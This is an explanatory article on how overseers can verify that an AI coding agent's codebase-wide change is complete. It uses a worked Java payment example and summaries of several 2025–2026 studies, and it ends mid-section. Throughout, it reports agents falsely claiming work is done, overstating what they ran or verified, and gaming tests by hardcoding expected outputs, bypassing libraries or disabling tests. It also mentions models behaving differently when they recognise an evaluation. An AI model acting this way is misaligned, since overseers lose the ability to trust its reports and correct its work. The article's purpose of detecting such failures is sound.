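# Checking that a codebase-wide change by an AI agent is complete

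## What a claim of completeness says

A codebase-wide change is a single change that must be made in many places in a program. For example, a team might replace a function that hundreds of files use, rename a concept throughout the code and settings, or move a product to another framework or programming language. Much of this work is refactoring, which *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines as restructuring existing code without changing its external behaviour. One of the 170 real changes in that benchmark replaces a single large header file in NASA's F′ flight software with a new entry point. It touches 244 files, including device drivers, build configuration and the templates the project uses to generate other code.

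Developers now hand such changes to coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit them and run commands in a live codebase over many steps. Each run leaves a session log of what the agent read, ran, changed and said. In the 20,574 sessions studied in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), the log consists of the user's prompts, the agent's replies and its tool calls. At the end the agent writes a report, and an overseer, who may be a person, a team or an automated process, must decide whether to accept the change. The overseer may have watched none of the work, and the report is often just a few lines that include a statement that everything is done.

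### The claim and its three parts

A change site is a place in the code, configuration, build files or generated files that somebody must alter for the change to be complete. The completeness claim is a universal statement about such places:

*For every change site s in scope S, the agent altered s correctly.*

An overseer checking a claim of completeness has to establish that the list of sites to change is complete, that the agent changed each one correctly, and that nothing else broke. The third requirement is part of changing a site correctly, because an edit that makes a distant part of the program fail is a bad edit even if it looks right in its own file.

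Let *T* be the set of sites in scope that need the change, and *L* the list of sites that somebody checks. Showing that every site in *L* is right establishes the same for *T* only if *T* ⊆ *L*, meaning that the list leaves out no site in *T*. Inspecting the sites in *L* can't show whether any are missing, so that requires evidence from another source.

### A constructed example

Suppose a Java payment program has a method `charge(amount)`, which must become `charge(amount, currency)`. Besides the method's declaration, 400 places must change. Most are direct calls. Some calls go through an interface, where the calling code names only a general type and the class that does the work depends on the running program. A few places are in generated code, which a build step writes from a template, so a hand edit lasts only until the next build. Other calls are reflective, meaning that the program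 assembles the method's name as text while it runs, then looks up the method by that name. Finally, some configuration and template entries reach the method through an alias such as `debit` and don't contain the word "charge".

| Kind of site | True sites | Altered | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calls | 352 | 346 | 6 |
| Calls through an interface | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| Generated code | 6 | 0 | 6 |
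| Reflective calls | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Configuration or template entries | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| **Total** | **400** | **370** | **30** |

The agent reports that it has updated all call sites. Its recall, the share of true change sites that a search finds, is 370/400, or 92.5%. Precision is the share of search results that are true change sites. If the agent edited only places that needed it, its precision is 100%, and would still be 100% if it had missed 300 sites instead of 30. The overall recall also doesn't show how widely recall varies by type of site, from 98.3% for direct calls to 20% for reflective calls and zero for generated code. A reviewer who opens edited files at random will see almost only well-handled direct calls.

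Oracle's *Chapter 13. Binary Compatibility*, part of the Java language specification, explains that adding a parameter to a method amounts to deleting the old method and adding a new one. In the example, the agent only added the new method. Java allows two methods with the same name and different parameters, so the six forgotten direct calls still compile and run as before, charging in whatever currency the old method assumed.

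Once somebody deletes the old method, leftover calls to it fail at different times. The compiler rejects direct and interface calls when it next processes their source files. Code that hasn't been recompiled may fail with a `NoSuchMethodError` when it links to the new version. Reflective calls can fail later still, because Java's `getMethod` takes the method's name as a string and looks it up only when the program reaches that line. OpenJDK's *Uses of Class* lists the `NoSuchMethodException` that this lookup can throw. If the line is in a yearly refund job, the failure may come months after the overseer accepted the change.

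### Why the list carries most of the weight

A single missed site makes the completeness claim false. Karl Popper's philosophy of science centres on the same asymmetry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, no set of observations can verify a universal statement, but one genuine counter-instance refutes it. Popper gave the refuting observation a standard form, "There is an X at Y". An overseer can report a missed site in the same form: "There is an unaltered call to `charge(amount)` at line 88 of `RefundJob.java`." Anyone can check this by opening the file. Popper also allowed that an apparent counter-instance may be a mistake. Line 88 might call a different method with the same name, such as one on a class that models batteries, so somebody has to read the code before counting it as a missed site.

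Unlike a scientific law, which covers endlessly many cases, a completeness claim covers a finite codebase, so in principle one could prove it by checking every case. However many correct sites the overseer inspects, the proof also needs separate evidence that there are no others. In the example, 370 correct edits are compatible with there being 370 true sites, or 400, or 4,000.

For the same reason, completeness cannot be measured against the agent's own list. If the agent's searches found 370 places and it changed all of them, its completion rate by its own count is 100%, no matter how many places the searches missed. Asking the agent to recheck its list with the same searches will give the same figure.

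Auditors have long had a rule for this. The PCAOB, the board that oversees US company audits, warns in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, that an auditor cannot detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. The auditor must sample from a source that includes the omissions. To find unrecorded sales, for instance, the auditor starts from the shipping documents. In the payment example, an overseer who inspects 50 of the agent's 370 edits cannot find a missing site, whereas a random sample of 50 places from a complete list of 400 would include at least one missing site about 98% of the time.

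In a real codebase, nobody has the complete list, but the overseer can get a second list made by a different method from the agent's. One source is static analysis, which examines a program's text without running it and can produce a call graph, a map of which functions may call which others. In *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness*, Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026) call such a graph sound if it captures every call that could occur in any execution, and explain that tools rarely achieve this because of features such as reflection. In their example, a short Java program stores a class name in a variable and loads the class by that name. The analysis tool OPAL omits the resulting call from its graph without warning. A call graph for the payment example would therefore probably include the direct and interface calls but miss many of the reflective ones.

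The aliases are a different problem, because the link between `debit` and `charge` lies partly outside the Java code. *Multi-Agent Coordinated Rename Refactoring (2026)* describes a system that follows structural dependencies from places already edited. Files that need the same rename may be connected only by a shared concept or a coding convention, so the system also searches by keyword. A keyword search would still miss the alias entries here unless somebody knew to search for `debit`.

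Benchmark results suggest that omitted sites deserve this attention. *RefactorPlatform* (2026) audited failed runs on RefactorBench, a set of multi-file Python tasks, and found that in 50.9% of the failures the model made the local modification correctly but did not update the code that depended on it. Shi and colleagues also found that failed attempts changed fewer files than the original developers' solutions did. Both findings describe only failed runs, so they show how such work goes wrong but don't measure how often it does.

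### The edits, and everything around them

An agent can list every required change and still not make them all. *WideSWE* (2026), a benchmark of changes that span several repositories, classes a failed run as "incomplete scope identification" if the agent never identified some required repository or change, and as "recognized work without delivery" if the agent explicitly recognised the work but did not do it. An overseer can catch the second kind of failure by comparing the agent's plan with its edits. Catching the first requires a list from a source other than the agent, because the missing work appears in neither the plan nor the edits.

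An edit can also be present but wrong. *WideSWE* describes adaptations in which the new call is there but the surrounding code fails to preserve the required input or error behaviour. In the payment program, an equivalent mistake would be `charge(amount, "EUR")` in code that serves customers in Japan. A search for the old form won't find this mistake, so somebody has to read the edit or run it. One way to run it is a differential test, which gives the old and new programs the same input and compares what they do. For a customer who always paid in the old default currency, both versions should write the same ledger entry.

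An agent may also make an edit but put it in the wrong version of the code. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines real conversations in which a user challenged a report and the agent admitted the problem. In one of them, the agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the main repository, but the pull request that the user cared about tracked a branch in a contributor's own copy, so the edits did not reach it.

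Checking that the change hasn't broken code elsewhere requires different evidence. A monthly statement that adds up charges might now add yen to euros, although it never calls `charge` and so wouldn't be on a list of call sites. The usual protection is regression tests, which passed before the change and must still pass after it. Most teams run them through continuous integration, a service that builds and tests the program whenever somebody submits a change. Passing tests are informative only if they would have failed on a faulty program. Developers check this with mutants, copies of the program with one deliberate small fault each. The tests kill a mutant if at least one of them fails. If an overseer puts one call back into its old form and every test still passes, the tests would not have revealed the agent's failure to update that call.

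Passing checks are also weak evidence that the list is complete. In another case from Yang and colleagues, a user wanted a dropdown for choosing a domain. The agent updated a form component and the server code, the build passed, and the agent reported "All changes are in place". But the separate controls for adding and editing entries inline on the same page still used plain text boxes.

### False completion and its neighbours

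A false completion is a report that work is finished when a required part is missing or does not work, whether or not the agent meant to mislead. The payment report is an example. The natural way to expose a false completion is with a done condition, which is a test, fixed before the work starts, that a finished change passes and an unfinished one should fail. One such condition could be that the program builds and runs with the old method deleted, though a run may never reach the reflective calls.

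A false claim of completeness is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. Two agents might make the same 370 edits and both report that they updated all the sites. The first never found the other 30 sites, while the second had four unaltered interface calls in its own search results and skipped them. The overseer should reject both changes because the code is equally incomplete, but the second agent's session log gives a further reason to distrust its reports. Research definitions tend to capture this difference without judging motives. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) say that an agent overclaims when evidence in its own context contradicts its final response, which fits the second agent and not the first. Yang and colleagues also count a claim as unfaithful if its scope or certainty exceeds what the records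 establish. By that wider standard, the first agent's "all" is also a problem unless its searches could have supported it.

An honest partial report, such as "I updated 370 calls, did not touch the generated code and did not search for reflective calls", can be entirely true of unfinished work. Smyth and colleagues gave agents sets of files to review and measured from the transcript which files they had opened. They sort incomplete reviews into admissions, omissions (the agent neither discloses the gap nor claims full coverage) and explicit overclaims. Admissions seem fairly trustworthy where somebody has checked them, though the sample is small. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, the record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure, and all nine unsupported reports were claims of completion. An admission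 covers only the gaps it names. If an agent admits that it skipped the six generated sites but says the rest is finished, it has still made a false claim about the other 24 unfinished sites.

The remaining case is a disagreement about scope. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a developer asked for pagination and wanted page-by-page navigation, but the agent built infinite scrolling. If the agent reported that pagination was finished, the report would be true of the task as the agent understood it. Tang and colleagues class this error as misreading the developer's intent, separately from inaccurate self-reporting. In 44.1% of the episodes where an agent misread intent, the developer had left a consequential gap in the request.

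The payment agent could try a similar defence by arguing that a configuration entry is not a call site. That removes eight sites from the scope and leaves 392, of which 24 are missing. Also excluding the generated and reflective code leaves 376 sites with 10 missing, and counting only direct calls leaves 352 with six missing. The report is false on each of these readings. If the agent had altered those last six, its report would have been true on the narrowest reading with 24 sites still outstanding. The overseer therefore needs the scope in writing before the work begins.

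## How often agents report unfinished work as finished

To decide how closely to check an agent's report that work is finished, an overseer needs to know how often such reports are false. The most direct measurement comes from Yang and colleagues, who studied ordinary coding sessions. Those sessions include small bug fixes, interface adjustments and deployments as well as large changes, so the results are only a starting point for estimating the rate in codebase-wide changes.

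The sessions are part of *SWE-chat*, a dataset of about 6,000 sessions from open-source developers. From this dataset, Yang and colleagues collected claims that agents had admitted were wrong, to see what kinds of false claims agents make. Separately, they took a random sample of reports to see how often false claims occur.

### What agents get wrong

Comparing each admitted claim in the collection with the session log established what was wrong with 339 of them. In 235 of these (69.3%), the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Smaller numbers misstated an observation such as a count or a check result (45 claims), gave a wrong or unproven technical explanation (42), or attributed evidence to the wrong file, service or version (28). A few claims belong to more than one group.

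The largest subtype is overstated completeness, with 110 claims (32.4%). In these, the agent claimed that a stated collection or implementation was complete or correct when an identifiable required part was missing. A false report about a codebase-wide change will usually be of this kind. In another 71 claims, the agent promised behaviour under a condition the code did not handle, and in 56 it treated an intermediate result, such as a test against a mock service, as proof that a feature worked.

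All of these are errors that a user noticed and the agent admitted. The collection excludes any forgotten call site that nobody noticed during the session, so it may understate how common such omissions are.

Agents that made false claims had often done real work. For instance, the agent that reported "Done" after pushing to the wrong repository had merged the changes properly and passed its tests. The user noticed the error because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent then pushed to the branch name it expected, but the pull request did not change. It next found the right repository, pushed the merge there, and confirmed that the pull request now pointed to the merge. The tests could not have caught the error because they checked the code but not where it had been pushed.

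A database migration in the same collection is closer to a codebase-wide change. The task required new, rebuilt and recovered tables to have the same indexes (structures that help a database find rows quickly). Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete". But if a table's key already combined several columns, the code stopped before the step that ensures the indexes exist, so any missing indexes would have stayed missing. Tests can pass even when no migration has happened, because the old code still works.

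In two more cases, the change spanned several places in the code and the agent missed at least one. One agent reported "7 locations updated" after adding a tooltip across an interface, but at one of the seven, a chart button, it had added the import and some explanatory data but no tooltip. Another agent raised a service's default query limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the findings. It had not updated the interface's search code, which still requested 100 results, so the new default never applied.

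Handling a false report took an average of 4.3 further user turns (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6). These figures cover only errors that surfaced during the session.

### The rate in a random sample

For the random sample, Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions and took one report from each where they could. After they removed reports that were out of scope or impossible to classify, 435 remained. One author compared the claims in each report with the log, and a second verified the result. As in the collection, a claim counted as unfaithful if it contradicted the records or went beyond them, but not merely because a test was missing.

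They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports, or 37.24%. Of those 162 reports, 100 contained two or more.

This rate covers every kind of unfaithful claim, even a wrong count of items on a to-do list, so the share of reports that falsely claim completion is probably lower. The method also misses some false completions. The annotators worked from the logs, and when the logs could not settle a claim, they left it unresolved but kept the report in the total. If an agent reported a complete rename but had missed twenty files that nothing in the log pointed to, the annotators would have had little reason to mark the report as unfaithful.

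Yang and colleagues also caution that the figure describes their sample, not the whole dataset. The developers had chosen to publish their logs, and their repositories were public, so a company's private codebase might give a different result. Most of the evidence also concerns one family of models. Tang and colleagues, who used the same dataset, found that Claude models produced 94.9% of its annotated responses.

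### Whether reporting is getting better or worse

Tang and colleagues used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to an agent's behaviour, then ran a second pass that discarded episodes the conversation did not support. This left 16,118 episodes from 20,574 sessions. Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of these episodes, less often than violations of explicit instructions (38.33%) and misread intentions (26.95%).

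That percentage is a share of complaints, not reports, so it can't confirm or contradict the 37.24%. The two studies also overlap, because Yang and colleagues collected false claims starting from 1,221 episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user turn fell while the share involving inaccurate self-reporting rose, so false reports did not necessarily become more frequent. For example, if episodes fell from 100 to 60 per thousand turns and that share rose from 20% to 25%, false reports would have fallen from 20 to 15 per thousand turns.

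Command-line sessions also became more common in later months, and inaccurate self-reporting makes up a larger share of the episodes there (26.66%) than in code editors (20.36%). When Tang and colleagues analysed the two settings separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant. Honest reporting therefore appears to have improved more slowly than coding, and the data give little reason to think it has become worse.

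Newer models may behave differently. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a summary of the system card Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5, the company documented six recurring failure patterns from 886 sessions of internal use. The model skipped verification steps that took almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Either habit could easily lead it to report unfinished work as finished.

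Anthropic reported that the next version, Mythos 5.1, was "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". The pressure came from system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to the model) that asked it to assert claims it knew to be false. Few overseers instruct an agent to lie about a migration, so this finding is only loosely related to completion reports.

The current version still needs some guidance on finishing. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes advice for when "A turn ends before the work is done", and separate advice on final reports. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but this concerns what the model agrees to do, not how accurately it describes its work. None of these findings include a rate at which agents report unfinished work as finished.

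Even a good honesty score in a system card could overstate how honestly a model reports its everyday work, because the model may report more carefully when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal states linked awareness of being in a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the model's automated audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changes the model's behaviour. An overseer who reviews many agent changes can get a more relevant figure by recording how many of the reports they check turn out to be false.

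### Claims of completion against admissions

All nine unsupported reports in the *AgentSWE* audit were among the 40 that claimed completion, a rate of 22.5%. The records contradicted none of the 21 admissions of partial work or failure, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as about 13%, at 95% confidence.

Six of the nine contradicted reports came from tasks in which the agent built something from scratch. In four of those six, the agent said its code worked or that it had verified the code, although it had never run the final version. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its program produced the required output for both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The other two reports contradicted feedback the agent had already received. Qwen3.6 said its web-research agent was complete and validated and that every citation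 resolved, one round after a judge had given both practice cases 5 points out of 100 and reported no matching citations.

An agent can also describe the wrong version of its own work. In one optimisation run, GPT-5.5's final report described improvements to a program file that appeared only in a later revision. The benchmark had kept an earlier, better-scoring revision, in which that file was the same as the original.

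### Which parts of the work go missing

*WideSWE* measures whether agents complete a change, not how honestly they report it, so it mainly helps overseers anticipate which parts may be missing. Each of its 120 tasks is a single feature or bug fix that requires changes in at least two repositories. The agent gets a workspace with all the relevant repositories, often alongside others that need no change, and must work out which to edit. A task counts as solved only if all the hidden tests pass in every required repository.

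The best of seven configurations, OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol, solved 51 of 120 tasks (42.5%) and completed at least one repository in 100 (83.33%). In the 49 tasks where it finished some repositories but not all, an overseer who tested only a finished one would have seen no sign that the change was incomplete.

Two annotators classified each failed run, starting from its final edits. If the agent had made substantive code changes in every required repository, they called the run a post-edit failure. Otherwise they read the log to see whether the agent had recognised the missing work. The table gives the results for four of the configurations.

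| Configuration | Tasks solved | Failures: work not identified | Failures: work recognised but not delivered | Failures: all repositories edited, result wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.6-sol | 42.50% | 37.68% | 2.90% | 59.42% |
| Claude Code, Qwen 3.8 Max | 37.50% | 21.33% | 5.33% | 73.33% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 35.00% | 25.64% | 6.41% | 67.95% |
| Claude Code, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.83% | 37.38% | 52.34% | 10.28% |

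Of the best configuration's 69 failures, 26 came from work the agent never identified and two from work it recognised but did not deliver. It therefore left at least one required repository without a substantive change in 28 of the 120 tasks, or 23%. One of those tasks asked for the same policy in the Go, Python and Ruby versions of a library from Sentry, which makes error-monitoring software. The agent declared, "The target is the Go SDK", and read some of the Python code only as a reference. Its Go version passed all 14 tests of the new behaviour, but the untouched Python and Ruby versions passed none of their 35. In a task involving Swagger, a set of tools for documenting programming interfaces, the agent inspected the second repository but wrongly concluded that it already worked.

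The large post-edit category includes missing edits as well as wrong ones, because the annotators classified runs by repository. If an agent edited a repository but missed a place inside it, the failure went in this category. In another Sentry task, the agent updated the code for web requests in both the Python and Ruby libraries. It missed Python's integration with Celery, a tool for running background jobs, which still overwrote data that it should have preserved. Similarly, Claude Opus 5 edited both repositories in a change to the Rust language's build system but left one entry point, `bootstrap.py`, on the old path. If the annotators had counted individual change sites instead of repositories, omissions would have accounted for a larger share of the failures.

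The mix of failures also affects which checks are worth running. Comparing the agent's plan with its edits could catch more than half of Gemini's failures. In one, Gemini planned to have the client compress requests and the server accept them, then made 113 read or search calls without implementing either. The same comparison would catch only two of the 69 failures with GPT-5.6-sol, because that agent rarely planned work without doing it.

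### Possible explanations

Training may be partly responsible. Developers train coding agents with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. An automatic test can score code, but scoring the accuracy of a report is harder. Tang and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that current training may therefore favour correct code and completion-oriented replies over honest reporting. In their data, faulty code fell as a share of episodes while inaccurate self-reporting rose, which fits this explanation. However, they could not determine a cause from the log in about 48% of the self-reporting cases.

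There is some evidence that rewards can teach a model to give empty assurances. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that simulates software environments learned to insert assurances of success into its output. An automated judge gave it higher scores although its accuracy had not improved. Some judges are harder to fool. In another experiment they cite, a fixed persuasive answer with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons. Neither result concerns a coding agent's final report. For future work, Yang and colleagues propose training agents with feedback on individual claims and comparing them under the same task conditions, which would be a direct test.

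Agents may also lose track of work during long tasks. In one *WideSWE* run, the agent recognised that two repositories of the MUI interface library needed repair, fixed the first along with its test setup, and stopped without editing the second. *WideSWE* investigated this by giving the same agent each repository in a separate run, for 89 tasks whose prompts could stay the same. The separate runs completed 12 of the 20 repositories that the joint run had left unmodified (60%), but only five of the 53 it had edited unsuccessfully (9.43%).

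This comparison supports splitting up a large change when the main worry is omitted work, although the separate runs solved fewer whole tasks (35.96% against 40.45%), in some cases because the agent could no longer consult related code. The comparison is weaker evidence that long contexts cause the omissions. Each separate run received only one required repository, so the agent no longer had to work out where to make changes, and the separate runs together used about three times as many model requests. Tang and colleagues also attributed only 4.3% of all their episodes to the loss of earlier context.

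A more immediate cause is that agents often skip the check that would have exposed the problem. Examples include the four *AgentSWE* reports about code that never ran in its final form and the easy verification steps that Mythos 5 skipped. The measured benefit of asking for more testing is uncertain. When *AgentSWE* told agents to write extra test cases and run their programs from start to finish, average scores on a document-translation task rose from 39.2 to 48.9, within the normal variation between runs. On a slide-making task, the average rose only from 29.6 to 31.2. These scores measure the quality of the finished program, so they don't show whether the instruction made the agents' reports more accurate.

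### Comparing the report with the session log

The first check an overseer can run uses only the report and the session log, with no new analysis of the code. It has four steps:

1. Split the report into separate claims, such as "I updated all the calls", "the tests pass" and "I pushed the change".
2. For each claim about an edit, find the edit in the version the agent delivered. If the report gives a number of places, count them.
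3. For each claim about a test or build, read the full output and confirm that the run came after the last relevant edit.
4. For each claim containing "all" or "every", find the searches behind it and look for results that the agent saw but did not deal with.

The third step would have exposed the four *AgentSWE* reports about code that never ran in its final form. It also helps when an agent filters a tool's output. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent ran a formatting checker but kept only a line that began "Checked 236 files" and ended "No fixes applied". It then reported "All clean", and a later run found a formatting error. The line showed only that the checker had run and made no changes; the checker could still have found problems. In the payment example, the fourth step would expose the agent whose own search results included four unaltered interface calls.

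Reading a long log by hand is slow, so Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare an agent's report with its log. The model receives the complete report and only the part of the log that precedes it, so a user's later complaint can't reveal which claims are false. It follows the categories of false claim from the first part of the study to pick out the checkable claims and compare each with the log. It then labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the supporting evidence and a reason.

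For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. The evaluation covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports in the random sample. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Result | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 (86.98%) | 289 (59.71%) |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
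| False alarms, out of 1,872 faithful claims | 42 | 78 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 90.93% | 78.75% |

An overseer who just asks a strong model to check a report will therefore miss about two in five of the unfaithful claims. FaithDetector misses about one in eight, and roughly one in eleven of its alarms is false. Some false alarms are easy to dismiss. In one, an agent said that installing a project's packages had created a lock file, which records the exact package versions. According to the log, the file was absent beforehand and the installation succeeded. The annotators accepted this as the normal effect of the command, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had confirmed afterwards that the file existed.

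FaithDetector caught 86.98% of the errors that were detectable from the logs. The annotators judged the claims from the same logs, so the 484 don't include false claims that left no evidence there.

The *AgentSWE* results give some idea of how many such claims there may be. In the tasks where agents built something from scratch, they claimed completion in 23 reports, and their own records contradicted six of them. Only three of the 50 runs in those tasks scored above 50 out of 100 on the hidden test cases, so at least 20 of the 23 reports must have come from runs that scored 50 or less. For at least 14 of those, the audit found nothing in the agent's own records to contradict the report.

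The same would happen in the payment program if the agent's searches never returned the 30 missing sites. The log would show the searches, 370 edits and a successful build, but not where the missing sites are, so the overseer would have to search the code for them.

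## Writing the claim so that it can be checked

Before the agent changes any code, the overseer should write down the scope, what counts as a change site, which exceptions are allowed, and when each part of the claim counts as done. An overseer who waits for the agent's report before defining "complete" can end up arguing about definitions, as with the configuration entries in the payment program.

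### Scope, sites and exceptions

A scope statement lists the repositories, branches and languages covered, and specifies whether configuration, generated files and documentation are included. For the payment program it might read: "The main branch of the payment repository, including Java source, tests, code templates, configuration and the developer guide, but not the archived reports." Wright explains in *Large-Scale Changes*, a chapter on Google's practice, that other developers bring back old uses while the change is under way, by copying existing examples or merging work they had already started. The overseer should therefore run the final checks on the version about to be merged.

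The scope can leave out work that an agent is likely to do badly. The fourth part of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, a series about the company's migration agent, Honk, describes moving about 1,800 data pipelines off two old datasets. Engineers found the affected repositories through code search and records of which pipelines read each dataset. The pipelines used three frameworks, and the engineers left out one, Scio, because Scio code varied too much between teams for them to write adequate instructions. A claim of completeness could be true of the remaining scope even if every Scio pipeline still read the old data.

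The definition of a site should describe what makes a place wrong, not just the text it contains. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes changing identifiers from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers. In its example, a line reads the first bit of a toy's ID by shifting the number 31 places. With the longer ID it must shift 63 places, but the old line still compiles. Defining a site as "any code that relies on the ID having 32 bits" would include that line, which "any place that declares the ID as a 32-bit number" would miss.

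In the payment program, a site could be defined as "any code, template or configuration entry that makes a charge without stating the currency". This covers reflective calls and the `debit` alias. Adding "or assumes that all amounts are in one currency" would also cover the monthly statement that sums yen and euros.

Each permitted exception needs a reason and a mark that somebody can count. Shen, Sosonkina and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Workflow for Legacy HPC Modernization*, used agents to convert 12 files of GAMESS, a quantum-chemistry package, from Fortran 77 to Fortran 2008. The agents kept 718 `GO TO` statements, which jump to another line, because restructuring them could have changed the program's behaviour, and they annotated each one. The team also postponed work on 1,066 `COMMON` statements, which declare memory that several files share. A reviewing agent checked that the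 number of deferral notes equalled the number of statements, so a statement skipped without a note would make the counts differ. Somebody still has to judge the reasons, because matching counts don't show that postponing the work was sensible.

### From an instruction to conditions that can fail

"Update all callers of `charge`" is a bad instruction because an agent can appear to satisfy it without doing the work. It could keep the old method and make it forward to `charge(amount, "EUR")`. Every caller would then reach the new method, the program would compile and the existing tests would pass, but customers in Japan would still pay in euros. The overseer could replace the instruction with these conditions:

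| Part of the claim | Done condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Direct and interface calls | The program builds from a clean copy with `charge(amount)` deleted | The agent missed a call or kept a forwarding method |
| Generated code | After somebody deletes and regenerates the files, none contains the old call | The agent edited the output but not the template |
| Reflective calls | Every job that looks up `charge` by name runs successfully, including the yearly refund job | A lookup still asks for the old parameters |
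| Configuration | A test payment succeeds through every entry that leads to `charge`, including `debit` | An alias still points to the old method |
| New behaviour | A payment in yen produces a ledger entry in yen | The agent wrote "EUR" into the call |
| Existing behaviour | Payments in the old default currency produce the same ledger entries as before | An edit changes the amount |

The overseer should first try the conditions on the unmodified program. Every condition except the last should fail, and if any of the others passes, it needs rewriting. For the reflective and configuration tests, the overseer can make the old method throw an error instead of removing it, so that the program still compiles.

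A single overall test is a poor substitute for separate conditions. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild a table component as a reusable library in another web framework. The 222 tests ran on a demo application that was supposed to use the library. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run these tests while they worked. In seven of those 12, the agent wrote at least one of four audited features directly into the demo and left the library's version unused or missing. All seven runs passed at least 221 tests. One delivered a single 1,758-line file and no library, yet the agent reported that it had implemented the component.

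Ma and colleagues disabled parts of the libraries to confirm which code the tests were running. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed with the library's resizing code disabled. In a Claude run that did use its library, 12 of the 29 failed. These runs covered only one task, so they don't show how common the problem is. An overseer can use the same method by making the new `charge` throw an error. If a payment still succeeds, it is taking another route.

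The instruction should also tell the agent when to do nothing. According to the second part of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025), engineers often reuse one prompt across many repositories, including some where the change is impossible, and agents tend to act anyway.

### One row for every site

The agent should return a record with a row for each site it found or received from the overseer. For the payment program, part of it might look like this:

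| Location | Status | Reason or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| `Checkout.java`, line 41 | Altered | Passes the customer's currency; the yen test failed before the edit and passes now |
| `Battery.java`, line 12 | Excluded | Calls an unrelated method that charges a battery |
| `LedgerClient.java` | Altered | Template edited and file regenerated |
| `RefundJob.java`, line 88 | Not examined | Found by text search; the agent did not open the file |

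"Not examined" must be an allowed answer. If the only choices are "altered" and "excluded", an agent that hasn't looked at a place has to leave it out or give it a false status. Explicit permission to admit failure may help. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave a small model tasks whose tests could not all pass, forbade it to edit the tests, and told it to report any failure. The model reported the failure in all 12 runs. The overseer can send rows marked "not examined" back to the agent or give them to a person, and should not accept the claim while any remain.

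Google's identifier migration used a similar record. Its software sorted each location into one of four groups: definitely not migrated, irrelevant, relevant but needing investigation, or left over for a developer to classify. It repeated the search and sorting every night until no locations remained to migrate. The search followed chains of references only to a distance of five, so it could miss more distant locations that still needed migrating.

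Each row should give enough evidence for a reviewer to check that site without repeating the whole job. For each GAMESS file, the agents delivered the new source, a log of changes, a test program and the expected output from the old version, so a reviewer could check one file without reading the other 11.

When an agent generates the evidence for a comparison, the same error can affect both sides and go unnoticed. For three of the GAMESS files, the build that produced the expected output and the new version were missing the same compiler setting, so their results matched. The error became visible only after the team standardised the build. The team also compared the program with expected values from the GAMESS maintainers, which didn't depend on the agents' build.

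### Keeping the tests out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit a done condition can make unfinished work pass. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures this risk with tasks whose tests can be passed only by cheating. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only instead restored performance on the solvable tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still cheat in other ways, such as writing code that recognises a test's input and returns the expected answer.

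In a codebase-wide change, the agent usually has to edit some tests because they call the old interface. The overseer can allow those edits while keeping the done conditions in a separate, read-only place. After the agent stops, an automated process checks the done conditions on a fresh copy of the delivered version. A few hidden inputs, such as a payment in a currency that the visible tests don't use, make it harder for the agent to pass by recognising the examples. The agent's edits to ordinary tests should have their own rows in the record, so that somebody can see whether it weakened or removed any tests.

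Spotify also runs its checks outside the agent. The third part of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) explains that the agent, Honk, can request a check but doesn't know which build tools or tests it will use. The system runs all the relevant checks again before it opens a pull request, and opens none if a check fails. Because some agents refactored unrelated code or disabled unreliable tests, Spotify added a language model as a judge to compare the edits with the original instruction. The judge rejected about a quarter of sessions, and the agent corrected its work in half of those. Spotify had not measured the judge's accuracy, so some of the rejections may have been wrong. *QCon London 2026*, a summary of a later talk by Spotify engineers, reports that the judge blocked valid changes.

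### A 189-file change with no existing test

Sometimes nobody has a test of the new behaviour when the work begins. Abenhaïm (2026), in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, reports such a change to an editor extension with 717,725 lines of TypeScript. The code assumed that a panel would stay open for as long as a model was writing its answer there. The new version had to let users close the panel and reopen it without losing or repeating any text. No human reviewed the code. The work had four stages:

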